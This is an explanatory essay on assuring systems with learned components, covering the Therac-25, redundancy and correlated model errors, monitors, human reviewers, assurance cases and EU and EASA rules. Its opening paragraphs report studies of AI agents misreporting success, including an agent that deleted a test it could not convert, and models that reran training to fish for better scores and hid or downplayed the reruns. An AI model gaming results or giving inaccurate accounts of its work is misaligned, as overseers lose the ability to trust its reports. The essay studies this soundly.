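The rate is far lower in ordinary use if one counts only serious cases. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. The two results are compatible because Tosato chose tasks that tempt an agent to skip files and counted any undisclosed gap. Still, 2% of Zhang's sample is about 170 sessions, and users cannot easily tell which ones are affected.

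*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models inflated their results when Epoch AI, a research group, asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Neither came close, but both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention them at all. Both models also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed from earlier work.

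Owen and Bye note that the descriptions of the methods were not directly untrue. These descriptions would pass a standard that covers only falsehoods but fail the broader one that Evans and colleagues thought too vague to enforce. For a research report, an evaluator can make the broader standard specific by requiring the agent to list every run, including discarded ones, and comparing the list with the log.

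A reader who sees only the finished report cannot compare it with the agent's log. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by AI agents and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review. Anyone relying on an agent's account of its work should therefore require the log along with the report, and have something other than the agent compare the two.

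## Designing the whole system around an unreliable component

An agent's log can expose a false report only if the agent cannot alter the log. More generally, engineers can limit the harm from a component that is sometimes wrong by surrounding it with more dependable parts, but only if the component cannot disable or mislead those parts.

### Neumann's total system

Neumann argued in *Toward Total-System Trustworthiness* (Communications of the ACM, 2022) that engineers should write requirements for hardware, software, networks, operators and surroundings together. Many of the properties people want depend on several parts of the system. For example, whether a patient gets the right dose depends on the prescribing software, the scales that weighed the patient and the nurse who reads the screen.

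Components that work well separately can combine badly. *The Big Picture*, a column in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of two components that each assume the other checks incoming data. It also describes the failure of AT&T's long-distance telephone network in January 1990. After one switch restarted, a neighbouring switch would crash if it received two calls within a hundredth of a second. That switch then set off the same failure in its own neighbours, and the crashes spread for half a day.

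A trusted part also inherits the weaknesses of whatever it depends on. Even the best encryption protects little if it runs on a compromised chip or operating system. Neumann criticized most secure systems of the 1970s and 1980s for a similar reason. They relied on a small trusted program to keep secret and unclassified data apart, but ran it on inadequate hardware. He wanted designers to trace dependencies so that no part relies on a less trustworthy one (the column prints the opposite, evidently by mistake). One project he cited, the CHERI processor design, restricts which memory each piece of software can use, so a faulty program is less likely to damage others. Researchers had proved that the design has several of its intended properties, but not that the chips match it.

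A learned component should have no control over whatever checks it. For example, a language model that drafts prescriptions should not be able to edit the drug formulary that the checking program reads, or switch that program off.

Neumann conceded that nobody could ever fully achieve total-system trustworthiness, and telling engineers to consider everything gives them no obvious place to start. His most usable suggestion is a more modest one, to check independently that a system's results are correct, or at least within realistic bounds.

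### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had no such check. It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

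An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10<sup>-11</sup>, with no justification. AECL later told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of use. Even without a failure, 2,700 hours would support a claim of no better than about one failure in 900 hours.

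| Overdose | What people made of it at the time |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The patient said the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | AECL blamed a microswitch, though it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed a 100,000-fold safety improvement after changing it |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | AECL ruled out a malfunction, and hospital staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad in search of another cause |
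| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | AECL's engineers suggested an electrical fault, and the machine was back in use 17 days later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | The hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the fault |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Investigators found a different software fault |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and quickly corrected the entry. The program could treat data entry as finished before she made the correction. One part of the program then moved the turntable to the position for electrons, while another kept settings meant for X-rays, and nothing checked that the two agreed. In the March accident, a concentrated beam delivered perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads to a patient prescribed 180.

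The console showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose of 6 of the 202 units requested. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The machine often stopped for minor reasons, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the beam struck the patient again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later, and the second Tyler patient died within three weeks.

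The final overdose involved a counter that the program increased at every set-up test. According to University of Texas lecture slides, a value of zero meant that all was well, but the counter could hold only 256 values. So on every 256th test it returned to zero, and the program skipped a check on the position of the equipment in the beam. According to the teaching case *Therac-25*, nobody can establish which software errors, if any, caused the first three accidents.

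### Why an interlock did more than the repairs

The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault that killed Therac-25 patients at Tyler, but injured nobody. Leveson and Turner explain that its protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The fault was only a nuisance at the University of Chicago, where the fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the trips to unusual editing sequences.

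The circuits worked although nobody knew about the fault. A repair can only remove a known fault, and the Therac-25 had more than one. In February 1987 an official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that even if AECL's latest fix worked, he was not convinced that the software was free of other dangerous errors. AECL's eventual changes included a hardware circuit that measured the radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse if the level was unsafe. Leveson and Turner concluded that "there is always another software bug" and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe.

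An interlock can also hide a fault, as it did in Chicago, where the fuses had been tripping since the university acquired the machine. Engineers should therefore investigate every trip, even when nobody is hurt. The interlock's sensor must also keep working during the emergency, which the Therac-25's detectors did not. Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, reports that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, so the backups may no longer be independent.

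Instruments can measure radiation, but not whether a sentence is true or whether a camera has failed to detect a pedestrian, so systems with learned components need other safeguards.

### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture lets a complex controller run the system until the system approaches danger, then hands control to a simpler one. The simple controller may be slow and inefficient, but it is small enough to test thoroughly or prove correct. Nobody has to trust the complex controller, as long as the switch happens in time.

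Suppose a learned system drives a delivery vehicle at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop. Detecting the danger and applying the brakes takes half a second, during which the vehicle travels another 10 metres. The system must therefore switch to the simple controller while the vehicle still has at least 50 metres of clear road.

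On a slippery road that halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs 90 metres to stop. If it still switches to the simple controller at 50 metres, it will hit an obstacle at about 14 metres per second, even though the controller does what its designers proved it would. A system that judged slipperiness by the windscreen wipers could make this mistake.

The people who approve this design therefore have to trust the simple controller, the switch, the estimate of braking distance and the sensor that measures the clear road. If that measurement comes from the learned system's own camera network, neither controller will respond to an obstacle that the network misses.

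The design also needs a safe state to switch to. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two systems that had one. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long, because backup procedures allowed a safe landing without it. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. The first Ariane 5 had no such state, because its guidance still depended on the unit that its designers had programmed to shut down.

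### A monitor for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks a system while it is in use. One kind estimates whether each input lies within the operating domain. If an input seems to fall outside it, the system slows down, declines to answer or calls a person. This could stop a sign detector from giving confident answers about images from a muddy lens.

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 lies outside the domain, and the monitor detects 95% of those but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones, misses 5 and raises 999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 11 is genuine, and people who receive them may learn to press a key and carry on, as the operator at Tyler did. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

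The monitor's detection rate is hard to establish. Testers can try it on fog, snow and mud, but they have no examples of conditions that nobody foresaw. A monitor built from the same data as the detector may also fail on the same inputs. And a network can be wrong about an ordinary image, which gives the monitor nothing unusual to detect. A designer can therefore count on the monitor only to catch errors caused by unfamiliar inputs, and only at the rate measured on realistic examples.

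### The arithmetic of redundancy

Redundant components do the same job separately, so that one can cover for another. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the system fails only if both do. If their failures are independent, that happens once in a million uses:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that affects both at once. The shared failures occur once in 10,000 uses, and the others, at 9 in 10,000 per channel, rarely coincide:

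0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00010081

The pair then fails about once in 10,000 uses, roughly 100 times as often as the independent calculation suggests.

| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 uses |
| 1% | 91,000 uses |
| 10% | 10,000 uses |
| 50% | 2,000 uses |

A third channel would hardly help if the same cause affected it, because the 0.0001 term would not change. The designer has to reduce the common cause or choose a channel that does not share it. For the airport braking alert, a second camera network would face the same glare as the first. Glare would not affect a channel that combined a map of the No Entry signs with the aircraft's satellite position, but that channel would fail if the map were out of date. Both channels would still depend on the alarm that warns the crew, and any redundant system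 depends on whatever compares or combines its channels' outputs.

### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

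The programs were very reliable individually. On a million further tests, six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that the expected number would have been only 127 if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

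About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson thought that the specification was clear and that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. They had concluded only that multiple versions might still help, but by less than a calculation based on independence would predict.

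In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Agents from different vendors wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

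Voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, while those that did averaged 416 failures, and no group exceeded 419. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the common one. None of the programs that OpenAI's Codex contributed to the 48 had any failures, so any one of them would have done better than the average group, although nobody could have known that from the first 200 tests.

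### Different models, same wrong answers

Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against about 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Buying models from two suppliers therefore does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

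In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong on about 0.4% of questions. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the vote did not show which model that was.

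Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on problems that all the models get wrong.

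Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers by testing how well a program could compress pairs of answers together. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. This improvement is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gain from independence in the two-channel example.

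### A checker that consults a source

A separate checker can compare each assertion with a trusted source and block any that the source does not support. A short program that looks up the permitted range in a formulary may be enough to check a drug dose. Checking a summary of a patient's history usually requires another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 300 are false. A checker that catches 90% of the false answers leaves 30, an error rate of about 0.3%. But if the checker makes the same error as the assistant on a third of the false answers, it approves all 100 of those and misses 20 of the other 200. That leaves 120 false answers, four times as many. If the checker also blocks 2% of the 9,700 true answers, users lose 194 correct answers, which count against the coverage floor.

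Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Those judges had no source to consult, so a checker given the right passage should do better. To test whether the checker relies on the passage, developers can alter a fact in it and see whether the verdict changes.

A checker that compares an answer with its source will pass any error the answer copies from that source, such as a wrong allergy record, so the source must be correct and up to date. The search also has to find the relevant passage. The checker will pass an answer that omits an important warning unless its designers built it to check for missing warnings.

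### The human reviewer

The experiments on over-reliance suggest that a person acting as the last safeguard will miss many errors, although designers often assume that the person will catch nearly all of them. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only 19.8% of images when the suggestion was wrong, and very experienced ones 45.5%. If 300 of a system's 10,000 outputs were wrong, about 241 errors would remain after review at the first rate and 164 at the second.

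| Share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects | Wrong outputs that remain |
|---|---|
| 95%, a hopeful assumption | 15 |
| 45.5%, as for the very experienced radiologists | 164 |
| 19.8%, as for the inexperienced radiologists | 241 |

The radiologists' rates come from one task and would differ elsewhere. About a quarter of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers who see an error only once in 33 outputs may catch an even smaller share of errors. A second reviewer who sees the same persuasive suggestion is not fully independent of the first.

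Asking people to form their own opinion first does not solve the problem. The physicians in the dermatology study answered before they saw the assistant's advice, but in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the assistant was wrong, they gave up their correct answer. Recording the first answer at least reveals the disagreement, so the system could send the case to someone who has seen neither answer.

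Reviewers also need independent information. Leveson and Turner write that operators cannot be made responsible for checking software unless they have some means of detecting errors. The operator at Tyler read the dose from detectors that the fault had overwhelmed, so more care on her part would have achieved little. A working camera might have prevented the second exposure. Someone reviewing an AI summary similarly needs the original record, preferably open at the relevant passage. The dermatology study suggests that a citation alone may make matters worse.

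Rejecting an output should also take no more effort than approving it, because extra work deters people from correcting mistakes. According to *The Operator Interface*, a Therac-25 operator could clear a "treatment pause" with a single key, while a more serious stop required a complete reset. The overdose at Tyler produced only a pause. If the machine stopped less often for trivial reasons, operators would have a reason to check each stop, and requiring an independent dose reading before restart would give them a way to do it.

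Managers can measure reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors in the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport X-ray screening does this with fake images of weapons. If nurses catch 60 of 100 planted dosing errors, and the planted errors resemble real ones, review removes about 60% of errors. To keep wrong doses below 3 in 1,000 after review, the assistant must make no more than 7.5 errors in 1,000. A designer who assumed 95% detection would have allowed the assistant 60 errors in 1,000.

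## Building the assurance case and judging it

By this point a team may have test results, a few proofs and a measured detection rate for its human reviewers. It still needs to explain, in a document called an assurance case, why this evidence justifies using the system.

In an invented example, a hospital wants a neural network to examine retinal photographs of people with diabetes and identify those who urgently need a specialist. The claim in the assurance case is that the network misses no more than 5% of urgent patients. The evidence is a test on 1,000 urgent patients, of whom the network missed 35. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the test patients resemble the hospital's own, and that 35 misses in 1,000 put the true miss rate below about 4.6% with 95% confidence. The argument also relies on assumptions, such as that the hospital will keep its present cameras.

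The conclusion of a case can be wrong even when every statement in the case is accurate. A reviewer therefore looks for doubts that could defeat the case, called defeaters. In this example, the doctors who labelled the photographs may have overlooked some urgent patients. Those patients would not be among the 1,000, and the network may well have missed them too.

### A case in six stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed at the University of York for writing an assurance case for a learned component. The method mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. The team writes the case while it builds the component, and each of six stages supplies part of the argument. This takes a lot of paperwork. AMLAS produces 34 items of safety evidence,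 according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked case for a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator.

A short case for the eye-screening network might look like this.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Where a reviewer should press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The network's job is to flag urgent patients, and a specialist sees everyone it flags | Hazard analysis of the clinic | Does anyone look at the patients it does not flag? |
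| 2. Safety requirements | The risk is acceptable if the network misses at most 5% of urgent patients and flags at most 10% of the others | Review by eye specialists | Who chose 5%, and does it apply to every group of patients? |
| 3. Data | The photographs match the clinic's patients and cameras, and the labels are right | Records of where the data came from and how doctors labelled it | Who is missing, and how did the doctors settle disagreements? |
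| 4. Learning | The team chose and trained a suitable model | Development log and internal tests | How many models did the team try? |
| 5. Verification | The network meets both limits on photographs its developers never saw | It missed 35 of 1,000 urgent patients and flagged 8% of the others | Who held the test data, and how do the results differ by camera? |
| 6. Deployment | The limits still hold in the clinic | Six-month trial in which doctors made the decisions | What happens to a blurred photograph? |

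The largest assumption in AMLAS is in its first stage, which starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and explicitly assumes they are correct. Without good grounds for the 5% figure, the network could be unsafe even if the other five stages were flawless. A reviewer therefore also needs to see the case for the whole clinic.

Requirements can also lose their meaning when engineers make them measurable. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a component must identify anyone present in an area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If accuracy means the share of images classified correctly, and only 5% of images contain a person, a component that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and passes. The eye-screening case avoids this by setting separate limits for missed patients and false alarms.

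Labels deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. They also mention a kidney-failure model that had excellent reported accuracy, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

Suppose the reviewer asks for results by camera at the verification stage and learns that 60 of the 1,000 urgent patients were photographed with a newer model. The network missed 6 of those, or 10%, against 3.1% for the rest. Six or more misses would occur about 8% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 5%, so this result neither proves a problem nor rules one out. The hospital can collect more photographs from the newer camera or exclude that camera from the operating domain. It should not apply the overall miss rate of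 3.5% to both cameras, especially if it plans to replace the old ones.

The guidance needs checking in places. For the deployment stage, Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of video frames and a system that compensates by taking the majority result over several frames. Taking the majority works only if errors in successive frames are largely unrelated, the same assumption that undermined the calculation for Pai's braking alert. AMLAS also calls for evidence that the test platform resembles the real one and that any mathematical model used in a proof behaves like the trained network. It develops neither argument, so a reviewer can expect those parts of a case to be thin.

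### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct.

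Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated its safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the fire hazard was among them.

The criticism applies well beyond one careless project. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a thick file of such evidence can make the conclusion seem inevitable. Leveson has objected to safety cases on these grounds. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK, reports that participants in a 2025 workshop on AI similarly worried that compliance assessments would turn into "box-ticking" exercises. Ready-made templates, such as those in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*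 (2026), could remind a team of arguments it might forget, but they could also make it easier to fill every box without thinking.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them much shorter. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby go further in *Assurance 2.0*, asking developers and reviewers to write down the doubts as well as the support. Someone then investigates each doubt, and the team may find that it was mistaken, change the system, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining risk and give a reason. In the eye-screening case, the newer camera would stay listed as an open doubt until the hospital gathered more photographs or stopped using the camera.

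This is a good reply, but the Nimrod's safety case was approved even though the fire hazard was already listed as open. Recording a doubt helps only if an open doubt about serious harm blocks approval until a named person decides to accept it. Teams may also list mainly the doubts they can easily answer. An outside reviewer can look for others, though the Nimrod project had an independent adviser too. It also helps to ask which doubts led the team to change something. If none did, either the team's work was unusually good or the team didn't seriously look for problems.

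### How they built it and how well it works

Some of the evidence in a case concerns process, such as how the team chose its data or who ran the tests. The rest concerns outcomes, meaning how the system performed in tests or in use. Reviewers need both kinds because each helps them answer different questions.

Only a test can show whether the eye-screening network misses 3% or 30% of urgent patients, but assessors can use the development log to judge whether to trust the result. If a team trains 20 models, each with a true miss rate of 5%, tests them all on the same 1,000 urgent patients and reports the lowest miss rate, that figure will typically be about 3.7%, assuming the models make unrelated errors. AMLAS guards against this by requiring teams to keep the final test data from the developers and record how they did so. In the finished argument, the test results support the safety claim,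 while the evidence about data and training supports confidence in those results.

When failures are too rare for any feasible test to measure, evidence of a careful process may be most of the evidence a reviewer has. But for an image classifier, it cannot replace a measured error rate.

A certificate for good process therefore has limited value to someone buying a particular model. France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, offers such a certificate, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as a quality assurance standard for machine learning processes. A hospital could take it as a sign that the developer keeps proper records, but should still ask for the model's miss rate.

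Regulators face the same choice when they write rules. The RAi UK paper concludes that existing rules more often address outcomes than processes, which gives developers flexibility but leaves them unsure what will satisfy the law. Judges may then have to settle the question with little technical help.

### European rules for AI in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to specify both kinds of evidence. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07* contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects will maintain the current level of safety. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft only through aviation law.

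EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works in a team with them, and Level 3 is advanced automation. The evidence required rises with the system's authority and the harm it could do. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that developers would have to define the operating domain, show that their data represents it, and set measurable performance indicators. A model could not keep learning in service, so any update would have to be controlled and documented.

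The numbers in the proposal concern the consequences of failure. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide on a website about drone rules, lists five classes of hazard, from fatalities to no effect, and five assurance levels. "Extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion operating hours. The guide says the specifications exclude any system whose failure could be catastrophic, so developers cannot yet use them to put a learned component in such a system. Developers would still have to derive the permitted error rate for their own model, as Pai did for the braking alert.

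Covering the operating domain may be the most demanding part. The specifications build on a concept paper in which EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and for stable behaviour across the whole domain, including its edges (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026)). EASA also wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking each one (*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026)).

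Three conditions, each divided into 10 bands, give 1,000 boxes, and a team could test them all. Ten conditions give 10 billion, which would take about 317 years to test at one per second. It is therefore reasonable to demand that every box be tested for a network with a few inputs, such as distance and speed. For a network that takes camera images, developers can meet that demand only by choosing a few conditions to divide, and a reviewer should ask which ones they left out.

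Much of this framework is unfinished. Comments on the proposal closed in February 2026, and EASA planned a second proposal to connect the specifications to existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control. EASA (2026) then took comments until 12 August on a new issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The industry standard ARP6983 / ED-324 is still a draft. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition for light aircraft, starts from the view that the existing certification specifications are inadequate for machine learning.

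### Article 15 of the AI Act

Outside aviation, the main European requirement is Article 15 of the AI Act. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured this. Robustness means being as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and measures to achieve it can include backups. Cybersecurity includes protection against people who tamper with training data or design inputs to fool a model.

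Article 15 contains no numbers, so the provider of the eye-screening network would choose what to measure, what level counts as appropriate and which patients to test. The provider could declare that the network finds 96.5% of urgent patients, and the article would not require a separate figure for the newer camera.

None of this is binding yet. It was originally due to apply in 2026 and 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in autumn 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay in July.

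| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Equivalent requirements under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to turn "appropriate" into something a tester can check, and a provider who follows an approved one is presumed to comply with the law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes their purpose as translating the legal requirements into concrete processes. Even when the standards arrive, a general one for uses as different as recruitment and medical imaging is unlikely to set an error rate for each. A product that meets the EU's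 Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a "significant change" to the design. A hospital could therefore buy an eye-screening network in 2030 that nobody had assessed against Article 15, although the law on medical devices would still apply. The exemption also gives the provider a reason not to improve the network. The recital that explains the rule does not settle whether retraining is a significant change. Retraining should count as one if the new version can behave differently on patients the old one handled well.

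The Act also leaves much of the judging to the people who wrote the case. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024) explain in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* that most providers of systems outside existing product law assess their own compliance. Among these systems, the draft they describe required an outside body only for biometric identification. A company that screens job applicants can therefore choose its own accuracy level and certify that level as appropriate, though market authorities can examine the system later.

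### No worse than before, or below a fixed limit

Whoever sets the level has to choose between a relative standard, which requires the system to do at least as well as the people or equipment it replaces, and an absolute standard, which limits harm regardless of how well they performed.

The argument for a relative standard is strongest where the existing service is poor. Suppose the hospital sees 500 urgent patients a year and its staff miss 8% of them, or 40. The network would miss about 18. A fixed limit of 2% would rule out the network, so about 22 more patients a year would go without urgent treatment.

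But it is often unclear what to compare the system with. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a retinal network that classified urgent patients as routine 13 times in a test, while one specialist did so 20 times. Specialists vary considerably, so a network can be better than one and worse than another. A rich hospital might compare the network with its best doctor, while a clinic with no eye specialist might compare it with no screening at all.

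A better average can also hide new kinds of harm. The network's 18 misses might all be patients photographed with the newer camera. A bad update could affect all the clinics at once, much as several Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying also gave a misleading comparison with the past.

Absolute limits deal with these problems better, and they also work for tasks that nobody did before. But somebody has to choose the number, and testing cannot demonstrate that a system meets the strictest limits. They are also less absolute than they look. Aviation's limit of one in a billion came from the accident rate of the 1960s, so it is an old comparison that regulators kept, and EASA's aim of maintaining the current level of safety is also a comparison.

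For most consequential uses, it makes sense to set two requirements. The system should do at least as well as the existing service for each important group of patients or users, because otherwise the change would leave some of them worse off. It should also stay within a fixed limit on failures that could harm many people at once, because the existing service may never have had such a failure and so provides no baseline.

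### Whether acceptable risk is the same as trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object to the whole approach. Working from the draft Act, they argue that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its law can do. Citizens might still distrust trustworthy systems or trust untrustworthy ones.

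Stettinger and colleagues fall into the habit they criticise when their paper presents a high-risk system as trustworthy once it fulfils seven requirements, including technical robustness, transparency and accountability. A benefits office might have a fraud detector that meets its declared accuracy of 97%, but the people it wrongly accuses would have had no say in whether a 3% error rate was acceptable. If the office also ignored their appeals, they would have good reason not to trust it, even if the error rate were lower.

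An engineer can answer that the law does not need to produce trust. Trustworthiness in the engineering sense already includes a judgement about how much failure is acceptable. The Act also requires more than low risk, including human oversight, record-keeping and information for users. Meeting these requirements may protect citizens even if they remain suspicious of the system.

That answers the charge of confusion fairly well, but it leaves open who accepts the risk. Hawkins and colleagues list the views of users and domain experts among the sources for an acceptance criterion. Article 15 lets the provider choose the level, though the provider rarely suffers the harm, such as going blind or losing a benefit. An assurance case can record, with little extra work, who set each limit, who accepted each remaining doubt, and whether anyone exposed to the risk took part.

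## Keeping the evidence valid in use and answering challenges to an output

An assurance case describes a system as it was when it was approved. The hospital in the eye-screening example may use its network for years while its patients, cameras and staff change, so someone has to notice when the evidence no longer applies. Someone will also eventually claim that a particular output is wrong, and may have to prove it in court.

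### What to watch after release

The hospital can monitor the photographs that go into the network, its error rate, how often specialists overrule it, and complaints. Changes in the photographs show up first. Every week, staff can check what share of the photographs comes from each camera, how bright they are, and what share of patients the network flags. Checking the share of patients flagged would have caught the pandemic surge in alerts from Epic's sepsis model within days.

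A change in the inputs is a reason to have specialists check a batch of recent cases, but it does not prove that errors have increased, because the network may work well on a new camera's photographs. Errors can also rise while the photographs look the same, for example if specialists start to count more conditions as urgent.

Measuring the error rate requires true answers, which arrive slowly. Suppose the hospital screens 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 need urgent treatment. At the 3.5% miss rate found in testing, the network would miss about 9 of them every six months. If the miss rate doubled, it would miss about 18. An alarm set at 15 misses in six months would go off about 3% of the time if the rate had not changed. If the rate had doubled, the hospital would have about a 77% chance of detecting it after six months.

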